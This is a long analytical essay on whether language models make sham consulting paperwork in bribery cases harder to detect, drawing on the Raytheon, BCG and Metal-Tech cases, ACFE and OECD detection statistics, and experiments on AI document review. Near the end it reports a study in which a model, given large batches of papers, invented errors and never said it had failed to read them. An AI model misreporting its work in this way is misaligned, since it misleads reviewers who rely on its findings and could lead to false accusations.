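In this case, staff noticed that the reports were vague and asked the agent for more detail. The country manager wrote a letter of complaint for the agent to send to a Raytheon executive, and the executive asked the country manager to draft the reply. Raytheon delayed one commission, but paid the agent a record $17 million in March and April 2020. The vague reports had alerted staff, but the people with authority to stop the payments did not do so. A language model could have made the reports detailed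 enough to satisfy the staff who asked. It would have made less difference to the managers and the lawyer who already knew that the country manager was the author.

The full facts about the agent came out after a merger in 2020, when new managers decided to cooperate with an SEC investigation already under way. The SEC does not explain what began that investigation. Corruption Tracker's *Raytheon's dirty business in Qatar* adds allegations from a private lawsuit, *Fouad v. State of Qatar*, to the official papers.

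### Boston Consulting Group: work product made to answer questions

Employees at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) falsified the deliverables after colleagues started asking questions. BCG's Lisbon office paid an agent in Angola about $4.3 million between 2011 and 2017 to help it win government contracts. The fee was 20 to 35% of each contract's value and went to three offshore entities. The agent passed part of it to officials connected with the economy ministry. In its letter *Boston Consulting Group, Inc* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice declined to charge BCG, which gave up its profit of about $14.4 million.

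When questions about the agent arose inside BCG, employees in Portugal backdated contracts and falsified the work the agent had supposedly done. The prosecutors do not describe the falsified work, so it is unclear whether a careful reader could have spotted it. But BCG writes reports for a living, and its employees could presumably produce a polished one without a language model, just as Raytheon's technical director could. Language models make good false text easier to produce for companies like these, but they could already produce it.

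BCG self-reported the matter after it found a suspicious e-mail from 2014. How it found the e-mail is not public. An e-mail like this can exist even when the file is in perfect order, because people prepare a file for reviewers but write e-mails to get something done.

### Metal-Tech: a tribunal asks for proof of services

Prosecutors and companies negotiate the facts in a settlement, but in *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. The Republic of Uzbekistan* (2013), three arbitrators had to decide what to believe. They heard the case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Metal-Tech, an Israeli company, had formed a joint venture with two Uzbek state companies to process the metal molybdenum. The venture failed, and Metal-Tech brought a claim under an investment treaty. The treaty protected only investments that were lawful when made, so Uzbekistan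 argued that Metal-Tech had used bribery to get its project approved.

The decisive evidence came from Metal-Tech's chief executive. At a hearing in January 2012, Uzbekistan's lawyers showed him a 2005 prospectus in which the company told investors that it had paid consultants to help run the venture. He testified that the consultants had provided other services, and that Metal-Tech had paid them about $4 million between 2001 and 2007. The tribunal learned this only when he was questioned, although the file already contained a contradiction.

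The tribunal then asked for proof of the services in three orders between February and April 2012. It requested the contracts, a list of payments, and eventually an account of what each consultant had done and when. Metal-Tech replied that the nature of the contracts made such a breakdown impossible. Its chief executive said the main contract, signed in December 2000, did not require the consultants to document anything.

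The tribunal was asking about legality at the start of the venture. Metal-Tech did produce some papers, but most concerned work that could have happened only after the venture existed, such as hiring guards and obtaining tax exemptions. The one letter from the right period, dated July 1998, was about a different project.

The consultants' backgrounds did not fit the services either. One worked on personnel matters in the Uzbek president's office, the second was a retired police colonel whose brother was the prime minister, and the third came from the pharmaceutical industry. The December 2000 contract nevertheless credited their company with full participation in the project's feasibility studies. The studies listed the people who had prepared them, and none of the consultants was named. The third consultant testified that he had not helped with the studies and that none of the three had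 the expertise.

This supports the argument that specific claims give investigators something to disprove. But the tribunal could check the claim because Uzbekistan had a strong interest in contesting it and the arbitrators could order evidence, whereas an accounts clerk has neither advantage.

The payments also looked odd. Metal-Tech paid the three men about $3.5 million, seven times its initial $500,000 capital contribution to the venture, and paid a fourth man another $900,000. More than 92% of the payments to the three went to companies in Switzerland, Uzbekistan and the British Virgin Islands. Metal-Tech made its last payments to the consultants' main companies in April 2006, the month the president dismissed the colonel's brother from government.

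The ICSID tribunal called the December 2000 contract a sham. It saw no need to decide which party had to prove corruption, because Metal-Tech itself had admitted the payments. Instead it asked whether the evidence established corruption with reasonable certainty, and it accepted that circumstantial evidence could be enough. Wolters Kluwer's *Metal-Tech Ltd. v. Republic of Uzbekistan* reports that, because of the corruption, the tribunal had no jurisdiction over Metal-Tech's claims or Uzbekistan's counterclaims. IISD's case summary, *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2018), lists no key date after the award, which suggests that nobody had overturned it by then.

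Of the four cases, easily generated text could have helped the company most in Metal-Tech, where the problem was a lack of documents. If the consultants had sent a plausible report every month from 1998, the company could have answered the tribunal's orders with a thick file. Language models make it easy to produce such reports regularly, so a complete absence of documents will probably become rarer in sham consulting cases. Even so, the reports would have had to explain what a retired police colonel contributed to a study of molybdenum processing, and the engineers who prepared the study could have contradicted them.

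### Which evidence better prose would have removed

The table gives a judgement, based on the case documents, on whether each item would have disappeared if the papers in the file had been fluent, original, specific and consistent with one another.

| Evidence | Case | Would better prose have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports copied from Wikipedia, other web pages and company files | VimpelCom | Yes |
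| Vague activity reports | Raytheon's agent | Yes |
| Hardly any record of services | Metal-Tech | Partly. Reports written at the time could have filled the gap |
| $2 million for 18 days' work | VimpelCom | Partly. Other dates would have looked better but clashed with e-mails |
| Studies resembling the real author's earlier drafts | Raytheon | Partly. Rewording hides the resemblance, but the drafts still exist |
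| Falsified work product | BCG | Unknown |
| Final payment one day after the reports arrived | VimpelCom | No |
| Executives' written objections to the deal | VimpelCom | No |
| An official as hidden owner | VimpelCom, Raytheon | No |
| Consultants without relevant qualifications or experience | Raytheon, Metal-Tech | No |
| Offshore payees | VimpelCom, BCG, Metal-Tech | No |
| E-mails about payments, timing and approvals | VimpelCom, Raytheon | No |
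| An incriminating e-mail from 2014 | BCG | No |
| The chief executive's testimony | Metal-Tech | No |

The number of rows in each group means little, since one could split or merge rows. It matters more that neither of the two items marked "yes" is known to have exposed anything. There is no sign that VimpelCom's managers questioned the plagiarism, and Raytheon's managers kept paying after their staff complained about the vague reports. The plagiarism later helped prove that Takilant had done no real work. If the reports had been original, prosecutors would have had to prove this from the owner's identity, the e-mails and VimpelCom's lack of any use for the reports.

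The table probably understates how useful textual signs have been. If a clerk rejects a copied report and the company quietly ends the contract, there is no bribe to prosecute and no published case. The VimpelCom e-mail about the Dutch entity's "strict compliance" gives a glimpse of such a deterrent, but it is public only because the payment went ahead. Prosecutors also tend to bring cases they can prove, which favours schemes with incriminating e-mails and traceable owners, so a scheme whose only visible flaw was a bad report might never have become a case.

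Selection also works in the other direction. Some schemes with excellent paperwork have surely gone undetected, even before chatbots, as Raytheon's studies nearly suggest. Four cases can't show how common such schemes are, but they do show that companies and consultants have run large schemes, some with terrible text and some with competent text, and that prosecutors and arbitrators have proved both kinds.

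### Whether a model also removes the ghostwriter

A language model's effect on who writes the paperwork may matter more than its effect on the text. Raytheon's technical director wrote the studies, its country manager wrote the agent's reports, and VimpelCom's managers wrote Takilant's invoice. A ghostwriter knows that the consultant did not do the work, can testify to it, and usually has to send the text to somebody. If the consultant can get the same text from a chatbot, investigators lose a witness and an e-mail trail, which are some of their best evidence.

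In the Raytheon case, at least eight of the e-mails cited by the U.S. Department of Justice contained a draft, an edit or suggested answers for the Qatari companies. Most of these might not exist if the consultancy's executive had written the proposals and outlines with a language model. There would still be the officer's messages about invoices, the executive's e-mail about waiting a couple of weeks, and the employees' discussion of how much the officer could do for Raytheon.

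Some of the eight would probably remain as well, because the ghostwriters also knew which answers would get a new company through Raytheon's background check and how Raytheon's purchasing staff worked out a rate. A chatbot can write a good general proposal, but it can't draw on a company's internal procedures unless somebody provides them, so the consultant would still have had reason to ask a friend at Raytheon.

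Other participants have jobs that a text generator cannot do. Somebody in the company has to order the work, confirm that it arrived and approve the payment. At Raytheon, two employees falsely certified the consultancy's progress. One of them was the technical director, who would have been a witness even if he had written nothing. VimpelCom and the official's representative exchanged drafts because they had to agree on a service and a date, which they would have had to do even with a chatbot.

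VimpelCom's most useful objector was a witness who had to approve the deal and disliked the price, the payee and the secrecy about the payee's owner. These objections did not depend on who wrote the consulting reports, because the reports did not yet exist.

A rough calculation shows when the loss would be serious. Suppose five employees know about a scheme, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it or confessing. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If a language model makes one of them unnecessary, the chance falls to 34%. If it allows a single manager to run the scheme with the consultant, the chance falls to 10%. The figures are invented, and people in a conspiracy do influence one another, but replacing one helper among many clearly matters much less than replacing the only one.

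Chatbot use can also leave evidence. A request for a report on work that nobody did, saved in an account or on a company computer, could be more incriminating than an e-mail with a draft attached. Investigators' ability to obtain that record would depend on whose account it was and how long the data was kept, and none of these cases involved such an attempt. An ordinary internal investigation searches the company's own systems, so it would not reach a consultant's private account.

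The effect should therefore be greatest in schemes where one manager and one consultant can arrange everything except the writing. In these schemes, the manager used to need a colleague with technical knowledge to write a passable report. If a model writes it instead, that colleague never learns that the consultant did nothing. The large schemes at VimpelCom and Raytheon involved too many approvals for two people to arrange. In the IACRC case, a model would not have replaced a ghostwriter, because the donor's employee invented the consulting firm and put together the gas study alone.

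## Surveys and case counts: how bribery comes to light

Four cases are too few to show how often a suspicious document starts an investigation. Larger counts suggest that documents did start some cases, but far fewer than people did. If reading documents rarely exposed anyone, investigators lose little when sham paperwork becomes more convincing.

### What first exposes fraud against an employer

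The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members every two years how fraud came to light. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest edition of its *Report to the Nations*, uses an online survey that examiners answered between July and September 2025. Each described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be over, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

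The table gives the shares for first detection. The last column is a judgement and not part of the survey.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Could a document's wording have started it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | Sometimes, if the informant had read the papers |
| Internal audit | 15% | Sometimes |
| Management review | 13% | Sometimes |
| Document examination | 5% | Often |
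| Account reconciliation | 5% | Rarely |
| By accident | 4% | Sometimes |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | Rarely |
| External audit | 2% | Sometimes |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | Rarely |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | Rarely |
| Confession | 1% | No |
| Other | 5% | Unknown |

Language models could weaken detection by internal auditors and managers as well as by document examination, since all three involve reading documents. Document examination's share is 5%. (In a table of losses in the same report, which covers fewer cases, it is 81 of 1,044, or about 8%.) Adding the shares for internal auditors and managers brings the total to 33%. But people who examine documents also find forged signatures, altered amounts and missing receipts, which have little to do with prose.

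If half the detections by document examination depended on textual signs, and language models removed those signs completely, two or three of every 100 known frauds would escape the check that exposed them. If the same were true of internal audit and management review, the number would rise to 16 or 17. That is almost certainly too high, because auditors also trace payments and count stock, and some of the frauds would come out later in another way.

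Many more cases involved fake documents than were detected by reading them. The fraudster had created false physical documents in 39% of the cases and false electronic ones in 28%; examiners could choose both. These figures do not measure how many of the fakes a careful reader could have spotted. Some may have been very good, and others as crude as the gas study in the IACRC case.

Internal auditors and managers still seem to detect about the same share of known frauds as they did before chatbots arrived. In ACFE's 2018 edition, which covered 2,690 cases, internal audit accounted for 15% of first detections and management review for 13%, the same as in 2026. Tips accounted for 40% in 2018 and 43% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). These steady shares are only weak evidence that document checks still work. The typical fraud in the 2026 edition ran for 12 months before detection, so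 many probably began in 2023 or 2024, when fewer people used language models. The shares would also stay the same if the number of frauds caught by every method fell by the same proportion.

### How far these figures apply to sham consultants

ACFE counts only fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. That includes a kickback a purchasing manager takes from a supplier, but usually not a bribe a company pays to a minister through a consultant, because the company is trying to gain from it. The survey would cover the conduct of the donor's employee in the IACRC case, but not the payments by VimpelCom and Raytheon.

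Corruption appears in 45% of the 2026 cases, but ACFE counts conflicts of interest, illegal gratuities and extortion as corruption, as well as bribery. Most of the corruption cases also involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 8% of all cases involved corruption alone.

The detection chapter of the 2026 edition does not separate corruption from other fraud. An older edition did, and according to the accounting firm Meaden & Moore, it found that tips exposed 50% of corruption cases, compared with 38% of thefts and 38% of financial statement frauds. The regional figures for 2026 fit this pattern. In Asia-Pacific and in Latin America and the Caribbean, 61% of cases involved corruption. Tips started 52% of cases in Asia-Pacific and 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean, while document examination started 4% and 5%. However, these regions contributed only 143 and 108 cases,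 and they differ from the rest of the world in other ways.

A plausible reason is that a bribe leaves less evidence in the company's records than a theft does. A stock count can reveal missing goods, but a consulting fee that matches its invoice leaves the accounts in order, and the payment to the official happens outside them. Investigators would then learn more from someone who knows about that payment than from the invoice. If so, the figures for all fraud probably overstate how often bribery cases start with document examination.

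### How the authorities learn of foreign bribery

The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) is older but covers the relevant crime. It analysed 427 cases concluded since the Anti-Bribery Convention came into force in 1999. Intermediaries took part in about three quarters of them. According to Global Compliance News' *OECD's Foreign Bribery Report Released* (2014), the intermediaries were agents, distributors or brokers in 41% of cases and corporate vehicles in another 35%. The corporate vehicles ranged from subsidiaries to companies that the bribed official secretly owned, and Mondaq's *Foreign Bribery Report Issued by OECD* also lists local consulting firms in this group. A sham consultant could fall into either group.

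The OECD's 2020 study found intermediaries in 81% of cases, but this doesn't show that their use had grown since the 2014 report, because the 2020 study covered only resolutions against companies, whereas the earlier report also included individuals. The 2014 data also came only from the 17 countries that had punished someone for foreign bribery, according to *OECD*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP. Countries that never prosecute contribute no cases, even if many of their companies bribe.

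Most often, the cases in the 2014 report came to light because companies or individuals reported themselves. This happened in 31% of cases, and another 13% emerged through mutual legal assistance, in which countries help each other with investigations, according to the law firm HFW. Mondaq reports that only 2% began with whistleblowers.

That 2% can be consistent with ACFE's 43% for tips because the two organisations count different events. ACFE asks how the fraud first came to light, while the OECD asks how the authorities heard about it. If an employee warns the compliance department and the company then goes to the prosecutors, ACFE would record a tip and the OECD a self-report. BCG's case in Angola would also count as a self-report, although an old e-mail first exposed the scheme.

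Whether documents mattered depends on what prompted the companies to come forward. HFW attributes most of their discoveries to due diligence, a broad term for checking a business or a partner. Such a check might turn up a plagiarised report, a strange payment or an owner who shares a surname with a minister. Document reading may therefore have played a larger part in exposing foreign bribery than ACFE's 5% suggests.

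The involvement of senior people limits what reviewing paperwork inside a company can achieve, as it did at VimpelCom and Raytheon. According to Mondaq, managers paid or authorised the bribes in 41% of the OECD's cases, and the chief executive was directly involved in another 12%.

More recent OECD figures do not establish how cases begin. The OECD's latest enforcement data, which run to the end of 2025, classify cases by offence and by whether the defendant was a person or an entity. A separate OECD study, summarised by anticor.world (2026), examined 31 cases that several countries resolved together between December 2008 and March 2026. All but one of the 114 resolutions came without a trial, so hardly any court heard evidence about how the scheme had surfaced. US authorities took part in all 31 cases, so changes in US enforcement, such as the pause in 2025, could alter future counts even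 if sham consultants did not change how they wrote.

### What a document does when it doesn't start the case

Statistics on how bribery is first detected don't show how documents affect the investigation that follows a tip. Suppose an employee reports that a consultant did no work, and an investigator opens the file. A consultant's report copied from Wikipedia would support the employee's story, but a fluent and specific one would make the complaint look like a grudge, and the investigator might close the case.

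Polished paperwork could hide more frauds by leading investigators to drop tips than by defeating document examination. If investigators dropped one in ten of the tips that now expose a fraud, about four of every 100 frauds that now come to light would stay hidden, nearly as many as document examination exposes. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. It would depend on whether investigators ask for anything beyond the file before closing a case.

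A tip may also have started with a document. Employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's 2026 edition, customers 21% and vendors 11%. If an accounts clerk recognised pasted text and called the hotline, that would count as a tip, even though the text raised the suspicion. ACFE does not report how informants learned what they knew, so it is unclear how many of the 43% came partly from reading documents.

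Like the published cases, the counts leave out schemes that a document requirement prevented or ended early. ACFE's examiners describe only their largest case, and companies do not normally call in a fraud examiner when a clerk returns a small, badly written invoice.

ACFE's figures on controls are weak evidence of this effect. Organisations with management review had a median loss of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without it, so review may limit fraud far beyond the 13% of cases it is first to detect. The comparison doesn't prove that review caused the difference. ACFE also found that larger organisations are more likely to have nearly every control it asks about, so an organisation with management review probably has several others. The figures also don't separate reading documents from the rest of management review.

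The survey also omits frauds that nobody discovered. If language models helped more schemes stay hidden, ACFE would see, at most, a smaller share of cases detected by document examination, which could equally result from fewer people reading documents. The total number of cases would not reveal the change either, because it depends on how many members answer the survey.

### What fraud examiners report about AI-generated documents

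Investigators can at least say whether they have noticed a change. In October 2025, ACFE and SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, surveyed ACFE members for ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026). The survey asked how the volume of several kinds of "AI-powered fraud schemes" had changed over the previous two years. One kind was "Generative AI document fraud/forgery", where generative AI means software that produces text, images or other content.

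SAS's press release *Study* reports that three quarters of survey respondents said this kind of fraud had increased slightly or significantly, and 55% expected a significant increase over the next two years. Only 7% considered their organisation more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent AI-powered fraud.

These answers are weak evidence about sham consultants. ACFE sent the survey to 77,392 members and got 713 usable responses, less than 1%, and members who worry about AI were probably more inclined to answer. Nearly half of the respondents worked in government or in banking and financial services, where a forged document may well be an identity card or a bank statement. A consultant's report on work that never happened was still issued by the consultant named on the cover, so it isn't a forgery in the usual sense, and many respondents may not have been thinking of such reports.

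The question also asked for an impression, not a count. Examiners notice AI-generated paperwork only when something gives it away, so their answers would leave out the most convincing examples. Conversely, news coverage could persuade examiners that such fraud was growing even if they had seen no new cases. SAS benefits commercially from alarm about unprepared organisations, though that doesn't make the answers false. The survey shows that many of the examiners who answered believe AI-assisted document fraud is growing, but not whether they have become worse at recognising a sham file.

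In the same survey, 79% of organisations use structured internal data, such as spreadsheets and databases, in their anti-fraud data analysis, while 34% use unstructured internal data, which includes text, images and video. Most of these programs therefore probably never analysed the wording of a consultant's report, so better wording would not affect them. Only 23% of organisations use data analysis to look for corruption and bribery, while 43% use it to look for fraudulent outgoing payments. A bribe booked as a consulting fee is also an outgoing payment, but a program designed to find duplicate invoices or unapproved transfers could miss it, because a manager approved it and the invoice matches the contract.

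## Controlled experiments on what the text reveals

Surveys can count only the frauds that somebody noticed. In an experiment, the researchers plant the flaw or know who wrote each text, so they can also count what readers and software miss. None of the experiments below used sham consulting files; their material ranges from film reviews to bank statements. Still, they suggest that model-written text contains very few long copied passages and few contradictions within one document. They also show that software can usually detect when a model wrote a text, but in most files this doesn't replace the lost warning signs.

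### Copied text

Matching software cuts a document into short overlapping strings of words or characters and looks up each one in an index of web pages or earlier reports. It then calculates how much of the document appears elsewhere and shows where. It can find only text that is in the index. A web search would have matched the Wikipedia passages in Takilant's reports to VimpelCom, but not the passages from VimpelCom's internal documents. A thorough rewrite also prevents exact matches, because it leaves no long string intact.

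Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how much models copy when nobody asks them to. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary writing requests, such as travel blogs, tutorials and recommendation letters. They then compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text, counting exact matches of at least 50 characters (about eight words). Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the average answer matched existing web text.

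Most of these matches were short. Only about 2.5% of the answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Many of the 50-character matches were stock phrases that two people could easily write independently. People writing stories, explanations and film reviews copied less, with a median overlap of zero.

Aerni and colleagues also found 135 human film reviews that matched the web for at least 80% of their length. Of these, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other websites. A report that a consultant pasted together would show similarly extensive matches, whereas a model's report would match the web in scattered phrases. Encyclopedia articles, which are probably the closest to the background chapter of a market study, had the highest overlap of any task, over 27% on average. But an honest analyst who quotes laws and official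 statistics could reach a similar figure.

These numbers describe models from 2024, and the web text ended in March 2022, so the true overlap was probably higher. It would have to be several times higher before a typical model-written report looked like a pasted one. Models do occasionally copy at length, and one reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Checking for matches is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but a lack of matches is little evidence that anyone did the research.

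The models also reproduced real quotations from news articles, sometimes attributing them to the wrong speaker or to no one. Anyone can look up a quotation, as readers have done with invented references in real consulting reports. Such errors show that nobody checked the draft, but some honest work also goes unchecked.

### Boilerplate and the likeness between model texts

Nobody seems to have tested boilerplate directly, but there is some evidence on the related question of whether texts from language models resemble one another. Aerni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Padmakumar and He, who reported that writing with a model can make people's texts less diverse.

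Stronger evidence comes from readers who can recognise a model's writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles in English, decide whether a person or a model had written each one, and explain why. Five of the readers often used models for their own writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article. They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features. Readers would be unlikely to do this well unless the models' articles had features in common.

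This likeness is a new sign that readers can look for, but it is evidence of the tool used, not of the consultant's intentions. It also makes similarity between reports weaker evidence of a common author than it once was, because two supposedly independent consultants may just have put similar questions to the same chatbot. A shared detail that a chatbot would be unlikely to produce twice, such as the same wrong company registration number, would still suggest a common author.

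To use similarity as a red flag, a reviewer would need to know how alike two honest studies of the same market usually are. There seem to be no figures for that.

### Vague descriptions

Most research on vagueness concerns people's accounts of what they did. In 2014, the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher published work on the verifiability approach. Details make a lie more convincing, but an investigator might check them, so a sensible liar gives details that nobody can check. The researchers counted only checkable details, such as activities with an identifiable person or actions that left a record, like a card payment. Truthful accounts contained more of them. In some later experiments, the researchers warned people that somebody might check their accounts, which tended to widen the gap because truthful people added more checkable details.

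The gap in checkable details between liars and truthful people is too small to decide an individual case. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, put it at roughly half a standard deviation in 2021. If the number of details follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a reader who suspects everyone below the midpoint between the two averages would suspect 60% of liars and 40% of truthful people, a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

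Most other cues are weaker. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined earlier experiments on 158 verbal and non-verbal cues to deception and found a median effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The same calculation gives a ratio of 1.08, which is nearly useless, so the wording of a lie was weak evidence even when liars had to compose it themselves.

The invented ratio of 6 for vague descriptions in the earlier worked example may therefore be too high. But people in these experiments were trying to sound convincing, while a consultant who writes "Fee" on an invoice has made little effort to. Vagueness of that sort may well have been a better warning sign than the laboratory results suggest.

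The experiments also tested accounts of the liar's own actions, so they are relevant to invoices and activity reports but not to a study of the gas market, which may not mention anything the consultant did. A consultant who worries that someone will check still has a reason to leave out meetings and visits, even if a model writes the text. It is not known whether sham consultants do hold back in this way when a model does the writing, and these experiments can't settle the question because they predate chatbots.

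### How often models contradict themselves

A long report gives its author many chances to contradict an earlier page. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models contradict themselves in fiction. They gave each model 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, searched the stories for contradictions and had to quote the conflicting passages.

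GPT-5 performed best, with 0.113 such errors per 10,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520, and the weakest systems made more than 3. At GPT-5's rate, a 10,000-word report would have about a one in nine chance of containing a contradiction. The real chance may be higher, since o4-mini could have missed some contradictions.

Errors were most common in facts and timelines, which is also where investigators look for contradictions in invoices and reports. Li and colleagues found that the number of errors rose roughly in line with length. *ConWriter* (2026), another experiment on long stories, found that some models made fewer errors per word in longer stories than in shorter ones. Long reports from a model therefore don't necessarily become less consistent towards the end.

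Inconsistencies could be less common in sham consulting papers than in stories, because a consultant can work from a short list of names, dates and amounts instead of inventing facts on every page. They could also be more common, because the consultant may produce an agreement in January, invoices every month and a report in December, perhaps in separate sessions with different software. *Lost in Stories* tested consistency only within individual stories, not across separate documents produced over a year.

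### How well people spot contradictions

The experiment closest to business paperwork tested people who review loan applications. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine financial documents, such as bank statements and tax forms. They used AI agents to change the holders' identities to those of three fictitious applicants. The amounts, dates and balances stayed the same. The editing left some mismatched account and taxpayer numbers, which the researchers knowingly kept.

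Three experienced reviewers each received one applicant's papers, without being told that anyone had altered them. They returned 132 judgements, of which only 14 (10.6%) raised a concern that the alterations had actually caused. All 14 concerned numbers that disagreed. The reviewers did worst when they had to compare one document with another:

| Mismatch in the file | Judgements | Reviewer raised a supported concern |
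|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers notice an invoice for work outside the contract by comparing documents, so the 6.4% is discouraging. The reviewers also remarked on shading and cropped-looking text in some statements, but the genuine statements looked the same, and none of their comments about appearance identified an actual edit.

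These percentages don't show how well compliance departments would do. The study had only three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30 in total to examine more than 40 files. A department examining a single $2 million contract should do better. Ren and colleagues included no unaltered files, so we don't know how many false alarms the reviewers would have raised. The researchers also work for a company that develops document-fraud detection, which gives them an interest in showing that people miss forgeries.

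### Models as reviewers of a single document

Language models are now fairly good at finding contradictions within a long document. Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global, tested this in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). Financial experts inserted inconsistencies into real documents with a median length of about 60 pages, and models had to find them. GPT-5 found 64% and the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%. GPT-5.5 scored 92% on reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics but only 60% on bond disclosures, which are longer.

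The models also reported inconsistencies that nobody had inserted. Experts examined a selection of GPT-5's extra findings and judged more than half legitimate. On average, GPT-5 found about one previously undiscovered inconsistency per financial document and about three per research paper.

If honest, professionally edited documents contain about one contradiction each, finding one in a consultant's report is almost no evidence that the work is a sham. The reviewer has to consider what kind of contradiction it is. A column that doesn't add up suggests carelessness, but a study that began three months before the client ordered it, as at Raytheon, needs a better explanation.

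False alarms are another problem. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, caught between 77% and 88% of self-contradictory documents but also flagged nearly 30% of clean ones. It was therefore about three times as likely to flag a self-contradictory document as a clean one, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether the contradiction meant anything.

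Results can also depend on which model the reviewer uses and how they word the request. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) looked for contradictions in ten companies' privacy policies. An older, rule-based program reported five contradictions, all false. Language models did better, but no genuine contradiction turned up with every model and every form of request. If a reviewer runs one model once and finds nothing, the document may still contain contradictions.

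### What happens when the workload grows

Investigators usually have more than one document, and some software divides a large file among several copies of a model, called agents, then combines their answers. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) tested how this affects the detection of contradictions between distant sections. He planted 16 contradictions in four documents, including a licence agreement and a fund prospectus. In the agreement, for example, one section capped an indemnity at 200% and another removed the cap for data breaches.

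Ten models reviewed the documents, first with one agent reading everything and then with five agents reading separate sections. Every model that could find the contradictions when working alone lost at least two thirds of that ability when the document was split, because each agent saw only one half of a contradiction and neither half is wrong by itself.

In the main experiment, the instructions to the agents named sections that didn't match the documents' real structure. Fukui therefore repeated part of it with correct instructions and one model, Claude Opus 4.7. Detection still fell from 70 of 80 contradictions to 12 of 80. An automated judge scored the answers with an answer key, which made its task fairly easy. The contract, invoices and report in a consulting file are therefore best given to the same agent where they fit. If software divides them among agents and finds no contradictions,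 that is poor evidence that they agree.

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, when asked to find errors in academic papers, reported errors that did not exist. The researchers had planted three kinds of error in the papers: spelling mistakes, claims with their meaning reversed, and absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They gave the model single papers, small batches, and six larger batches of eight papers each.

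| How the model received the papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time (2 papers) | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Batches of 3 and 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the larger batches, the model returned neat tables of invented errors, with page numbers and reasons. It reported a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. It had apparently inferred the kind of answer the researchers wanted. It never mentioned that it had failed to process the documents.

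The cause is uncertain. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open them. Batch size alone is a doubtful explanation, because the model did well on a batch of seven but badly on batches of eight. The experiment used one model, on its free tier, and scored one run for each batch size. Current systems may behave differently.

An investigator should still take the result seriously, because an invented contradiction in a consultant's file could lead to a false accusation. An easy remedy is to search the source document for every quotation in the model's output. Parekh and colleagues did this automatically. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does the same for lawyers who review companies before a takeover. If the system can't find a quotation in the document, it doesn't highlight it as evidence.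 This check catches invented quotations, but the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real one.

### Contradictions across many documents

The takeover system also shows what software for whole sets of documents could do by 2026. It sorts contracts and other papers, and extracts answers to set questions. Hübers and colleagues have tested the sorting on two real sets of 76 and 73 documents. They have planned but not yet built a check for contradictions between documents, which is the check an investigator would most want for a sham consultant's file.

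Work on Wikipedia suggests that checking documents against each other for inconsistencies is feasible, at least with a person in charge. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* describes a tool that retrieves related passages from across the encyclopedia and shows an editor where they may conflict. Experienced editors who used it found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time. However, Wikipedia articles are public and mostly well organised, while a company's papers on one consultant may be spread across several departments.

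Simple rules can do some of the checking without interpreting any prose. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) work with a system that checks identity papers. One rule tests whether the date of issue was a working day, and another tests whether document numbers rise with the date. A company could check invoices in a similar way. Schmidberger and colleagues warn that a document may fail a rule and still be genuine, and that an expert has to decide.

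Better software helps both sham consultants and investigators, but contradictions among a consultant's own papers should become rarer faster than investigators get better at finding them. The consultant has only one small set of papers to make consistent, which is the kind of task models do best. The investigator may have thousands of files from hundreds of consultants.

### How well software recognises machine authorship

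An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Most detectors are trained on examples of human and machine writing, then give each new text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones.

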